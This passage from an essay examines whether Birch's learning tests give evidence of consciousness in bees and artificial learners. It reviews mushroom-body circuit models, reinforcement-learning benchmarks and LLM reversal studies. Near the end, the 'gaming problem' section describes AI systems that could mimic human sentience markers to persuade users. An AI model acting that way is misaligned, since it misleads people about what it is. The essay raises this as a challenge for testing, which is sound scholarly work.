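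Peng and Chittka modelled more complex learning. Their model has one output neuron for good odours and another for bad ones, and they based its settings on what is known about insect brains rather than fitting them to bee behaviour. It reproduced negative patterning, which means learning that lemon and mint each come with sugar, but their mixture does not. A circuit that only adds up the values learned for each odour must fail at this, because two good odours would add up to a very good one. The model succeeds because some Kenyon cells respond only to the mixture. If a cell needs six active inputs to fire, for example, and lemon and mint supply three each, it fires only when both are present, and the circuit can learn about the mixture separately.

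The model also reproduced peak shift, in which bees given sugar with one odour and punishment with a similar one respond most strongly to a third odour that differs slightly more from the punished odour than the rewarded one does. Peng and Chittka conclude that such abilities may be no harder to compute than simple conditioning. This would help explain why honeybees that learned simple discriminations well also tended to do well at patterning. Peng and Chittka did not report testing the model with a time gap or a reversal.

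Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's model did succeed at reversal learning. It has 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 neurons that carry feedback between them. A computer first adjusted the wiring among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons over many practice tasks, as a stand-in for evolution. The researchers then fixed that wiring and gave the network new odours, which it could learn about only through the dopamine rule.

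The network learned simple associations, unlearned them when the reward stopped, and succeeded at second-order conditioning. It could also do reversal learning, which it had not been trained on. Versions without feedback failed. In second-order conditioning, a network that has learned that lemon predicts sugar must then learn that mint predicts lemon. For this, lemon alone must trigger dopamine, which requires a pathway that carries what the network has learned back to the dopamine neurons.

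Second-order conditioning and quick changes of value are two of the five features of unlimited associative learning. If 300 simulated cells can do both, those features may need much simpler circuitry than Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka suppose. However, a computer had optimised the wiring for related tasks, so the model shows only what a circuit of this size can do, and a real fly may do it differently.

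*Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) presents a model in which dopamine signals the difference between the reward a fly gets and the reward it expects. Under the simple rule above, the fly keeps learning as long as sugar arrives, until its connections can change no further. In this model, a fly that expects a reward of 0.8 and gets 1 has a signal of only 0.2, so it learns less as its predictions improve. If the same fly gets no reward, the signal is −0.8, which could speed up reversal learning. The model reproduced many conditioning experiments, including tests of blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue when it accompanies one that already predicts the outcome.

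*A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* gets a similar levelling-off by having output neurons excite dopamine neurons. In *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila*, Zhao, Widmer and colleagues (2021) report fly experiments that simple association between odour and shock doesn't explain well. As alternatives, they suggest that dopamine may signal either the error in the fly's prediction or the value that the prediction should reach.

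Webb (2024) surveys 25 years of such work in *Beyond prediction error* and judges that the mushroom body's learning rule is still an open question. This is a problem for a sceptic who wants to explain how bees learn, but less of a problem for one who claims only that some simple circuit could learn the same things.

Bees may also have more than one circuit for learning odours. In *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies*, MaBouDi, Shimazaki and colleagues (2017) used a model to test whether a pathway that bypasses the mushroom bodies is enough for simple associations. But honeybees seem to need their mushroom bodies for reversal learning.

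### Results the models don't yet explain

The simple trace rule can't time a response. When the odour returns, the same Kenyon cells fire as soon as it starts, and their changed connections affect the response immediately. So the rule produces partial trace conditioning, which is all that bees have clearly shown with odours.

A fading mark also explains why real bees responded during the odour, although the model in *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* had predicted a later response. That model had no lasting mark. It changed only the connections of cells that were active while the sugar was there, which in trace conditioning are the cells that respond after the odour ends. Paoli and colleagues suggest that something, possibly attention, prolongs the memory of the odour itself. A fading mark would have the same effect without attention, so their result counts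 only against this particular simple model.

Properly timed responses would be harder to explain. A circuit could produce them if different cells fired at different moments after the signal and dopamine selected the cells active at the right time. Paoli and colleagues' model works like this while an odour is present. It doesn't explain how a bee could recognise the odour immediately but delay its response until the end of an empty gap.

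Distractors are a bigger problem. A stroke with a feather should not remove a chemical mark from a connection that carries information about smell, yet it stopped honeybees from learning across a gap. A modeller could add a chemical that wipes out the marks whenever something startling happens, but would then also have to explain why a pulse of citral in the gap made bees learn better.

A fixed time constant also can't explain why honeybees can bridge a longer gap after practicing with a short one. Dylla and colleagues cite similar evidence from flies, which learned better when the intervals lengthened over five trials than when they shortened. Practice must change either how long the stimulus trace lasts or how much of it the insect needs.

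The circuit model is weakest at explaining links between senses. Guo and Guo's flies linked an odour with a pattern before either was paired with reward or punishment. In that case, *D* is zero in the simple rule, so *Δw* is also zero and the circuit learns nothing. A model would need another route between the senses. One candidate is Okray and colleagues' DPM neuron, which connects visual and odour-sensitive cells in the fly.

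Odour-only models such as Peng and Chittka's also don't explain how bumblebees recognise by touch a shape they have only seen. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* comes a little closer to explaining how honeybees apply to sights a rule they learned with smells. It describes a model, based on the honeybee's mushroom bodies, of how bees learn to choose a stimulus by whether it matches the last one.

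### Worms and snails

Some animals without a mushroom body can also learn across gaps in time. According to Rivi and colleagues, the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can link events that are seconds apart. They report that this depends partly on receptors for the chemical glutamate, including a type related to one that mammals use in trace conditioning. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they mention the ability only in one sentence about learning to avoid things, and one of the two works they cite there is, judging by its title, a study of learning about food.

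If the result holds, bridging a short gap takes little neural machinery. Anyone who thinks the worm isn't conscious should then give partial trace conditioning very little weight in bees. Anyone who is undecided about the worm should find out whether it can also time its responses, reverse quickly and link two neutral signals from different senses. A worm that could only bridge the gap would fit Birch's approach, because he looks for a cluster of abilities.

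The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* can bridge much longer gaps. Experimenters put sugar on a snail's lips, which makes it feed, and later apply potassium chloride, which it finds unpleasant. Afterwards the snail makes fewer feeding movements when it tastes sugar. This works when the two stimuli are minutes to hours apart. Rats can likewise learn to avoid a new flavour if they fall ill just once, several hours after tasting it.

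A mark with a 5-second time constant would vanish long before five minutes had passed. For 30% of it to remain after that time, the time constant would have to be about 250 seconds. So either some marks last far longer than others or taste aversion works in another way. Rivi and colleagues say there is little direct evidence that these snails can learn standard trace conditioning, and suggest that the snails' taste memory may last only because nothing else competes with it during the gap.

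They propose a test in which a brief flow of water acts as a distractor, with gaps from 15 seconds to five minutes. Their verbal theory, published in 2026, has two stages. A quickly fading sensory record covers short gaps, and attention sustains the memory across longer ones. They predict that distractors will interfere most when gaps are long and signals are weak. If distractors made no difference even at five minutes, a passive mark would be the better explanation, and learning across a long gap would not be evidence of attention, let alone consciousness.

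### Whether a mechanism replaces consciousness

In *Bumble bee visual learning*, Guiraud, Gallo and colleagues (2025) trained bumblebees on patterns made of a constant bar and a variable grating. The bees learned quickly and remembered the bar better than the grating. The researchers think two familiar features of conditioning may explain this: animals respond to things that resemble what they have learned, and they can learn less about an unreliable part of a signal when a more reliable part is present. They warn against using complex cognitive concepts that the results don't require.

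A sceptic can extend the argument to consciousness by saying that if a circuit of a few hundred cells can do the task, consciousness adds nothing to the explanation, and we have no reason to suppose that the bee is conscious.

As it stands, this argument would count equally against consciousness in humans, because human learning has a mechanism too. A complete account of the brain of one of Clark and Squire's aware volunteers would describe every step from the tone to the blink as one cell affecting another, but nobody would conclude that the volunteer hadn't consciously heard the tone. Defenders of Birch's approach infer consciousness from the human evidence that conscious perception helps with these abilities, and from whether the abilities appear and disappear together. They can add that they never claimed a bee's learning was too sophisticated for a simple circuit.

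A better version of the sceptic's argument starts from the same human evidence. People who didn't notice what the tone predicted didn't learn, though their synapses were presumably working normally. If a fading chemical mark were enough for learning across a gap, these people should have learned too. So healthy, awake people seem to rely on something more than a mark, at least for timed blinks. In Tye's terms, the model supplies a defeater, because if bees do rely on a mark alone, they pass the test in a different way from people, and the human evidence doesn't apply to them.

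A model of how a bee could pass a test without being conscious makes passing weaker evidence of consciousness, even if we don't know that the model is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscious bee has a 90% chance of passing and an unconscious bee has a 30% chance. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a bee is conscious should be 75% confident after it passes. If, because of the model, she thinks an unconscious bee would have an 80% chance of passing, she should be only about 53% confident.

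This argument is strong against partial trace conditioning and a single quick reversal, which the simple rules reproduce well. But a feather or a flash disrupts trace conditioning and not delay conditioning, and the argument is weak here because a passive mark would give no reason to expect that difference. The best way to answer the sceptic is therefore to run more masking experiments rather than set harder learning tasks.

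### What a rival explanation must reproduce

A list of separate models, each built for one task, is not yet a rival explanation of the cluster. The sceptic needs a model that meets stricter conditions:

1. One circuit, with one group of settings, learns across a gap, reverses quickly and links neutral signals from two senses.
2. It fails where the animal fails. A model honeybee should be unable to learn with a ten-second interval on its first trial, and should do worse when reversals come too fast.
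3. It loses trace conditioning but not delay conditioning when a distractor interrupts it, and still learns better with a second odour in the gap.
4. Its parts do the same work in the animal. If the model depends on a certain group of neurons, silencing them in a real insect should have the effect that the model predicts.
5. It predicts something that nobody has yet observed. Paoli and colleagues did this, and the failure of their prediction about trace conditioning was more informative than another good fit to old results would have been.

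If someone runs Birch's full masking experiment on bees and all three abilities disappear together, the model must reproduce that pattern too, and the weaker masked signal can't be the only reason it does.

How the model passed the tests would matter as much as whether it passed. If fading marks and opposing output neurons were enough, the sceptic would have a good case that bees pass without relying on conscious perception. But the circuit might work only after the modeller adds selective attention and a way to share one signal among many systems. Several theories identify consciousness with processes of that kind, so their supporters could then accept the model as an account of how a bee is conscious.

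## Running the three tests on artificial learners

Engineers run versions of Birch's tests on computer programs, usually to find out how well a program remembers or adapts rather than whether it is conscious. Artificial learners can pass tests of trace conditioning and quick reversal learning, and at least one robot has recognised by touch something it had only seen. But many programs have had far more training before the test than an animal gets in its lifetime, so a tester has to work out how much of a program's success comes from learning during the test.

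### How a program learns to expect an event

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Many such agents estimate a value for each situation, which is the reward they expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers can use the same method to predict any event by treating the event as the reward. The method is called temporal-difference learning, because it compares each prediction with the one that follows. The temporal-difference error is:

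*δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

Here *V* is the prediction, *r* is the reward on the next step, and *γ* is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the agent moves *V(now)* a little in the direction of the error.

Suppose an air puff worth 1 comes four steps after a tone, and the discount is 0.9 per step. One step before the puff, the correct prediction is 1, because the next step's outcome isn't discounted. Two steps before, it is 0.9, and three steps before, 0.81. At the tone, it is 0.9 cubed, or about 0.73. Once the agent has learned these values, none of these steps produces an error.

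The predictions build up backwards from the puff. If they all start at zero and the agent corrects half of each error, the first trial changes only the last prediction before the puff, raising it to 0.5. The second trial raises the prediction before that to about 0.23, and the prediction at the tone stays at zero until the fourth trial. Many programs speed this up with an eligibility trace, a fading mark like the one in the insect-brain models, which lets the first puff change the prediction at the tone.

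This assumes that the agent can tell the steps apart. An agent without memory receives the same input at every silent moment, whether it is waiting for the puff or between trials. If a puff comes about once in 100 steps, the agent's prediction during silence settles at roughly 0.1. Its prediction at the tone settles at about 0.09, because it has learned only that silence follows. An eligibility trace can raise the prediction at the tone, but the prediction falls again in the gap, a result close to partial trace conditioning.

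One remedy is to give the agent time-tagged inputs, such as one that is active only two steps after the tone. Another is to use a recurrent network, which takes its own previous state as an input, so that some record of the tone persists and changes during the gap. Either agent can produce the rising series 0.73, 0.81, 0.9, 1. If it is also built to blink when the prediction passes 0.95, it will blink just before the puff, as full trace conditioning requires.

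### Benchmarks built from animal experiments

*From eye-blinks to state construction* (Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) turned the eyeblink experiment into a standard problem for comparing programs. A signal lasts four time steps. The event comes 7 to 13 steps after the signal starts, or 14 to 26 or 20 to 40 steps in the harder versions, and the next trial starts 80 to 120 steps later. Ten irrelevant signals appear at random, even during the gap. The most frequent appears about every 10 steps and the rarest about every 100.

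The researchers measured the squared difference between each program's prediction and the correct discounted value. The memoryless program predicted almost nothing during the gap. Programs with hand-designed, time-tagged inputs did well at all three intervals. All the recurrent networks did well at the shortest interval, but at the two longer ones their success depended on how the researchers trained them.

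The usual training method traces each error back through a fixed number of recent steps to identify the connections that contributed to it. At the middle interval, which averaged 20 steps, the better networks needed training that went back at least 20 steps. At the longest interval, even 40 steps was not enough. A method without this limit allowed one type of network, the LSTM, to predict accurately at every interval. But the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the network's size, so doubling the network means about 16 times as much computation per step.

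A harder problem, trace patterning, presents eight signals at once, each either on or off. The event follows only 8 of the 256 possible combinations, and one trial in ten breaks the rule. A program must recognise a combination and remember it across the gap, so the task combines two of the five features of unlimited associative learning. The hand-designed inputs failed because they recorded each signal separately. Even the best recurrent networks were accurate only at the shortest interval.

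The programs also learned slowly. Rafiee and colleagues note that they needed thousands of trials, whereas animals learn eyeblink conditioning in a few hundred.

Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the network to make the training method without a time limit computationally practical. Each of their recurrent trace units stores a pair of numbers that work like the hand of a clock. A signal sets the hand, which then turns by a fixed angle and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. If it turns 10 degrees and keeps 95% of its length each time, after nine steps it has turned a right angle and is 63% as long. Its position therefore depends on how long ago the signal came. During training, each unit learns its own angle and rate of shrinking.

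With the same amount of computing per step, these units predicted the event more accurately than two other recurrent designs. When the researchers gave those designs more computing and let them look back 45 steps, longer than any interval in the task, only one matched the units' accuracy, and only with a larger network.

These benchmarks test only prediction, but Elelimy and colleagues also tested action. A simulated arm received a target's position only at the start of each attempt and then had to reach for the target. Agents with a version of the new units did best. Artificial learners can therefore predict an event across an empty gap, time the prediction, and, in a different task, act on a signal that is no longer present.

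Trace conditioning is less informative for large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots. The test is demanding only for a system that has to carry the signal forward in a limited memory. A language model usually receives the whole conversation again each time it produces an answer, so a signal that ended ten lines ago is still in its input, whereas a bee no longer receives the signal during the gap.

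### Reversal without changing any connections

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the strengths of its connections. The insect-brain models also reverse a preference by changing connections. But a recurrent network can adapt to a reversal without changing its weights.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) explains how. Researchers train a network on a long series of related problems, such as choosing between two slot machines whose odds differ each time. The network receives its own last choice and reward as inputs. Training slowly adjusts the weights to increase reward over the whole series, and the best strategy is to try both machines and then favour the better one. The researchers then freeze the weights and present new machines. The network still tries both and gradually settles on the better one, because its internal state keeps a record of the results, so the slow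 training has produced a second, faster kind of learning. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), such networks do almost as well on simple tasks as algorithms whose long-run performance is known to be close to the best possible.

How fast a network should switch depends on how often the odds changed in training. Suppose one machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a player is 95% sure that the left one is better. A loss on the left is four times as likely if the machines have swapped. After one loss the player should be about 83% sure, after two 54%, and after three only 23%, so the player should switch after the third loss in a row. A player who had seen many swaps in training would start out less sure and switch sooner.

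Researchers at DeepMind developed this account and have suggested that the human prefrontal cortex adapts to new tasks in a similar way, through its activity rather than slow changes to its connections.

### Language models that stick to the old choice

Language models can also adapt with frozen weights, because their input contains the record of earlier trials. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets, E and V, 250 times per run. In some phases, choosing one planet was rewarded 80% of the time and choosing the other 20%. In other phases, the odds were reversed or equal. The instructions included a warning that the better planet might change. Each model completed 200 runs with the phases in a fixed cycle and 200 with them in a random order.

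| Player | Order of phases | Switched after a loss | Trials before leaving the old choice | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | – | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

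All three models nearly always repeated a winning choice, but they switched after a loss much less often than people did. DeepSeek barely responded to losses. People usually found the newly better planet within one trial. Gemini and GPT usually took three to seven, well under Birch's limit of about a hundred.

A low rate of switching after a loss isn't a fault in itself, because ignoring a single loss can be sensible when the better planet loses one time in five. DeepSeek's count of 27 trials includes trials from later phases, in which the old choice may have been right again, because each phase ended after at most 16 trials. Total wins are a poor measure of performance because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so a player choosing at random would win about 125 times. Most of the scores are close to that because the task moved to the next phase as soon as a player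 began choosing well.

The models also seem to stick to a choice when nothing has reversed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), the same researchers had earlier models choose repeatedly between two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. The models usually began with the first one listed. In at least 90% of runs at the least random setting, the model chose one option at least four times in five. A tester who saw only the trials after a reversal could mistake this general tendency to repeat a choice for a failure to detect the change.

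Models from 2024 had more trouble when a whole rule changed. In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 16 of them on a task in which the player must discover whether to match cards by shape, colour or number. On average, the models got 80% right under the first rule, shape. They got 44% when the rule changed to colour and 26%, about chance with four cards, when it changed to number. They had mostly kept sorting by shape, and they got 76% when that rule returned. None of the models learned to anticipate a simpler reversal that came every two trials, but Birch's test doesn't require learning such a pattern.

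In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether a learner could reverse a whole set of responses after one error. People and models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir". The correct answers to all four words then flipped without warning. A learner that works out that all the answers have flipped can get the second word right after a mistake on the first, while one that treats each word separately must make a mistake on all four.

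In the sessions that showed this leap, people were right on the next word over 90% of the time and models about 80%. These figures are inflated because the researchers selected the sessions for good performance on that same trial. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. People produced them significantly more often than models did, and among models with published weights, larger ones produced them more often than smaller ones.

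### What changes when a model is told what to do

A model may fail to switch because of how it approaches a task rather than because it cannot learn. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave language-model agents several groups of software tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and without notice this changed to either a group that had worked before or a new one. In a control condition, the reliable group stayed the same.

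GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 out of 1 on Ye's measure of switching, yet it finished the task on 87% of turns after a change to a new group of tools. The measure multiplies the shares of calls that went to the right group after each change, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 usually called the right tools but also called others, perhaps as a precaution.

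Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while two less capable models hardly improved. The stronger models could evidently use the feedback once the instruction gave them a policy for it, but the higher scores don't show that they discovered the policy themselves.

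A description in the prompt can also make a model less flexible. In *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies*, four leading models of January 2026 chose whether to play rock-paper-scissors against Sam or Alex. One opponent was easier to beat for the first 40 rounds and the other for the next 40. When the prompt described the initially easier opponent as a weak player, all four models responded less to the reversal, and the effect was largest in GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. People also tend to trust a stated rule over their own results.

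Current language models can therefore pass a single quick reversal, but not all do so reliably, and the results depend heavily on how the task is worded. Developers have already replaced many of the tested models with stronger ones, so the failures may not be lasting limits.

### Matching what a system sees, hears and touches

Many programs that handle more than one sense rely on a shared space. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. During training, the developers use huge numbers of captioned pictures and adjust both networks so that the lists for a picture and its own caption become more alike, and the lists for mismatched pairs become less alike.

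In a simplified example with two numbers per list, a photograph of a dog might become (0.8, 0.6), the caption "a dog" (0.6, 0.8) and the caption "a trumpet" (0.8, −0.6). To measure similarity, the program multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The photograph scores 0.96 with "a dog" and 0.28 with "a trumpet", so the program picks "a dog". Another network can add sound or touch to the same space if it learns to produce matching lists from recordings or pressure readings.

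Two kinds of input can become linked through a third. Meta's ImageBind, released in 2023, learned from pictures paired with text and from video paired with sound, but never from sound paired with text. It could still match a recording of barking with the word "dog", because training had given both of them representations similar to those of dog pictures. Guo and Guo's flies, by contrast, formed their link between senses during the experiment.

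A robot has done something closer to what Solvi and colleagues' bumblebees did. In a 2019 study, Pietro Falco and colleagues had a robot observe 15 objects by sight and then identify them by touch alone, without having touched them before. It was right well over 90% of the time. A single feature such as sharp corners would not be enough to tell 15 objects apart, as it might be for the bees' two. However, the robot learned only what each object looked like. The researchers supplied the connection between look and feel by designing a common description of shape for the two senses.

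Artificial systems therefore pass tests of recognition across senses. Birch's claim concerns learning a new link, which neither ImageBind nor the robot demonstrates. If a tester played a frozen matching network a new tone with every blue square, the network would treat tones and squares exactly as before, because it has nowhere to store the pairing. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures or sound as well as text, could in principle keep the pairs in its input and look them up. To check this, the tester should use tones and shapes with no familiar connection, and ask about them only after presenting the pairs.

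### Telling learning in the test from earlier training

Training can contribute something different to each test, so the checks differ too.

| Test | What training or design may supply | What the system must learn in the test | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | A memory that lasts about as long as the gap | Which signal matters and when the event comes | Make a former distractor the signal, and change the gap |
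| Reversal | A readiness to switch after losses | Which option pays now | Use new options, and include runs with no reversal |
| Cross-modal learning | Familiar links, such as how round things look and feel | A new, arbitrary link | Reverse the pairing for half the copies of the system |

Rafiee and colleagues' recurrent networks are the least confounded case because they started with no experience of the task. But the designers had matched the discount to the average interval and set the rival programs' time-tagged inputs to fade at a suitable rate. If a program works only at the interval it was designed for, its score overstates what it has learned.

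Zeng and Wang trained models on other sequences from the same kind of task, with different words and orders. This raised the share of sessions in which a model flipped all its answers after one error from 16% to 76%. The trained models still had to learn during each session which answers were currently right, but they had already learned the more impressive part, that the answers flip together.

Practice on similar tasks doesn't guarantee success, though. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a task with several reversals. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), it had to make its own choices in a task with one reversal. It switched only weakly on average, and in some of its 32 runs it didn't switch at all. Predicting a person's next choice from the previous ones is easier, because a program that mostly repeats the last choice will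 often be right.

Language models have probably also read descriptions of reversal experiments, so renaming the options is not enough. *Reflection-Bench* lets testers change the odds and the timing of the reversal, which stops a model from reciting a memorised answer but not from applying a memorised strategy. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt without changing their weights, suggests more targeted changes. A tester can change only what earns a reward and leave everything the system observes the same, so that recognising the task does not help. The tester can also swap what the actions do, so that "left" moves the system right. A system that assumes each action always has the same effect will then fail.

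Testers can also run a check on programs that they can't run on bees. They can save a copy of the system before the test, let it learn, and then erase its record of the session or restore its original weights. If the system still gives the right answers, it didn't need to learn them in the session.

No system in these experiments took all three tests. The networks that bridged long gaps, the language models that reversed their choices and the robot that recognised objects by touch were separate systems, so their results can't show whether the three abilities occur together in an artificial learner.

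## Judging what a pass by an artificial learner shows

If a single program learned across a time gap, adapted quickly when rewards were reversed and linked signals from two senses, few people would conclude that it was conscious. Sceptics about insect consciousness use this reaction as an argument. As Birch summarises it, bees do many impressive things, but engineers could design a robot to do the same, and nobody would think it conscious. Anyone who counts the three abilities as evidence of consciousness in bees has to explain whether they are also evidence in robots, and if not, why not.

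### The case for treating programs like bees

The facilitation hypothesis is about perception and learning, not nerve cells. Birch also gives brain structure no significant role when he assesses invertebrates, so he can't easily appeal to it to discount a program's pass. If consciousness would explain why a bee's three abilities appear and disappear together, it could explain the same pattern in a program.

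A critic can object that trace conditioning takes only a few lines of code, since a programmer can tell a computer to store the tone, count four steps and blink. A defender of equal treatment can reply that the test should exclude systems built to pass it. Scientists similarly give more credit to a theory that predicts a surprising result than to one adjusted afterwards to fit it. An engineer's aim explains the success of a program she built to blink on time, but it explains much less if she built the program to run a warehouse and it turns out to have all three abilities and to lose them together under a mask.

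The designer's intentions matter only indirectly. Two identical programs provide the same evidence, even if one engineer had consciousness in mind and the other wanted to automate a warehouse. The tester should ask whether the program has parts or training that help with the test and with little else. If the ability surprised the program's makers, or if the program is older than the test, that is a sign that it doesn't. The more specialised the program is for the test, the weaker the evidence from a pass.

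By this rule, the recurrent networks that Rafiee and colleagues trained on their eyeblink benchmark get no credit for trace conditioning. But the rule excludes only one other explanation for a pass. A memory that helps a robot navigate a warehouse may also let it link a tone to a puff of air that comes after a gap, whether or not the robot is conscious.

### What bees share with people

The evidence that consciousness helps with these abilities comes from human brains. It applies to another learner only if similar processes produce the abilities in that learner. Bees and people both have nerve cells that communicate through synapses and use chemicals such as dopamine in learning, and they inherited much of this from a common ancestor. A program did not inherit any of it, so there is less reason to think that it passes the tests in the way people do.

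This argument is much stronger for a chicken than for a bee. The last common ancestor of bees and people lived more than half a billion years ago. If that ancestor wasn't conscious, any consciousness in bees evolved separately, and ancestry gives little reason to expect it to help with the same kinds of learning as in people. Bees and people are still made of the same sort of cells, but philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

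In an essay excerpted by York University's news site, YFile (2023), the philosopher Kristin Andrews and Birch argue that replacing carbon with silicon would not be an adequate reason to withhold precautions if the system's organisation stayed the same. Their concern is that most AI systems are organised quite differently from any brain.

Natural selection favoured bees that forage well, not bees that pass tests of consciousness, so a bee is more like the warehouse robot than the program that counts to four. A sceptic might still say that this selection equipped bees to pass, since a bee that keeps visiting empty flowers goes hungry. A quick reversal is therefore unsurprising in a forager, and is weak evidence on its own.

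### The gaming problem

Systems trained on human writing raise a further difficulty, which Andrews and Birch call the gaming problem. Systems that feel nothing can use human-generated data to "mimic human behaviours likely to persuade human users of their sentience", even if nobody intends to deceive.

Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, explains why an AI system's access to information about the criteria undermines his strategy of looking for many different markers. The strategy works with animals because the whole set is much more likely to appear in a conscious animal than in an unconscious one. An intelligent AI system with this information could produce the whole set for reasons other than consciousness, much as a company that knows what customers look for can fake concern for the environment, so more markers of the same kind would add little evidence.

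Chatbots probably have no incentive to fake reversal learning, since few users would take it as a sign of feeling. They could still have learned it by imitating people, because their training text includes many stories of people who changed their minds when something stopped working. If consciousness helped those people adapt, a chatbot that continues the pattern may reflect their consciousness rather than its own, as a recording of a scream reflects the pain of the person who screamed. Imitation can't fully explain the behaviour of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, because they stuck to losing choices far longer than people did. But a closer match to human behaviour wouldn't be better evidence of consciousness, since imitation could also produce it.

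Masking has the same problem. A language model given the text "the word flashed for 17 milliseconds and a pattern covered it" can infer that it is supposed to fail. The tester would have to hide the stimulus without describing the masking to the model.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed keeping an AI system away from human writing about consciousness and then asking it about ideas such as reincarnation. It is hard to teach a system enough language to understand the questions without teaching it the answers. Birch's three tests avoid this problem because they need no language.

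A small agent that has learned only from tones and coloured squares has no human behaviour to copy, so the gaming problem as Andrews and Birch define it doesn't arise. But Birch's later examples are broader. He describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that grimace when trainee doctors press too hard. Their designers programmed the grimace directly and didn't mean to fool anyone, but a visitor might think the robots were in pain. A small agent can raise the same difficulty if its designer gave it exactly the memory that the test requires.

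Small agents are easier to test fairly than chatbots because researchers can list everything that went into them. They are also the systems people are least inclined to think are conscious.

### Finding a mask for a program

To apply the masking step to an artificial learner, a tester needs a program that can process the same stimulus in two ways, one of which might be conscious.

An ordinary backward mask won't work on many vision programs because they analyse each frame separately, so a pattern in one frame can't interfere with the frame before. Adding noise to the picture only weakens the signal. A researcher could instead remove or disturb a stage inside the program that many of its parts share.

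Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, used small simulated agents that learned to act by copying a program that already had the right answers, so the agents never saw human text. One agent had a workspace of four memory slots, whose contents went to the part that chose its actions. Another also had a "self-model", which received the workspace contents, the agent's memory and its intended actions, but not the scene itself.

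Without its self-model, the agent did its task about as well, but its confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. Phua compares this to blindsight. Switching the workspace off completely caused the measures of how widely information was available to collapse. The effect of only shrinking the workspace is less clear, because Phua's abstract describes a gradual decline while the introduction reports little difference between the sizes tested. This discrepancy matters because global workspace theory predicts a sudden change.

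The workspace agent was extremely fragile to noise because broadcasting spread the noise along with the information. The agent with a self-model resisted noise even with the self-model turned off, so the self-model can't be the reason. Phua also adapted a test that doctors use on brain-damaged patients, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Awake brains give more complex responses than brains in deep sleep. The workspace agent gave less complex responses than agents without a workspace, so a measure of consciousness that works in people may mislead when applied to a program.

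These experiments tested what each theory's mechanism does, so they don't show whether Birch's three abilities would fail together. Phua ran at most 20 copies of an agent in each condition, and only five in some checks. The workspace was also simpler than the theory requires. Signals didn't compete to enter it, and when it was full, new information replaced whatever was in the first slot.

A bigger problem is that when a designer has routed an ability through one part, losing the ability along with the part shows only that the system works as designed. The workspace agent chose its actions using what came through the workspace, so switching the workspace off was bound to impair its performance. The confidence ratings likewise came from the self-model, so switching that off was bound to disrupt them.

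Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the study concerns only whether information is available for use. On some theories, it isn't so obvious that the agents are not conscious. The blog post *The edge of sentience in AI*, which discusses Birch's book on the subject, lists very small implementations of global workspace theory as a possible source of artificial sentience.

Removing the workspace also differs from masking because it affects every stimulus at once. A closer equivalent would block one signal from entering the workspace and let the others through. To avoid assuming that the workspace theory is right, the tester could disable each part of the program in turn until she found one whose loss abolished trace conditioning but spared delay conditioning. A program may have a thousand parts, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 50 of them by chance.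 As with bees, she would therefore need to test reversal learning and cross-modal learning on fresh copies.

Even a clean result might only mean that the three abilities share a short-term memory, as it might in bees. But the tester can look for such a memory directly in a program.

A different experiment would give a researcher more evidence about whether an artificial learner is conscious. Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) showed people and rhesus monkeys a cue that always appeared on the opposite side of the screen from the target. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species learned to use it and found the target faster than with uninformative cues. When it lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed them down. Unconscious processing therefore had the opposite effect from conscious processing, rather than just producing weaker learning.

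A tester could gradually lengthen the cue to find the duration at which a program's responses switch from slower to faster. Suppose they switch at 60 milliseconds, and the program also begins to succeed at trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning at about that duration. Signal strength would explain this poorly, because tasks of different difficulty should need signals of different strengths. But an engineer could build a program to do all this too, so the entry rule would still apply.

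### The Digital Consciousness Model

Another approach is to treat the three abilities as a small part of a much larger body of evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combined 206 indicators, including trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning.

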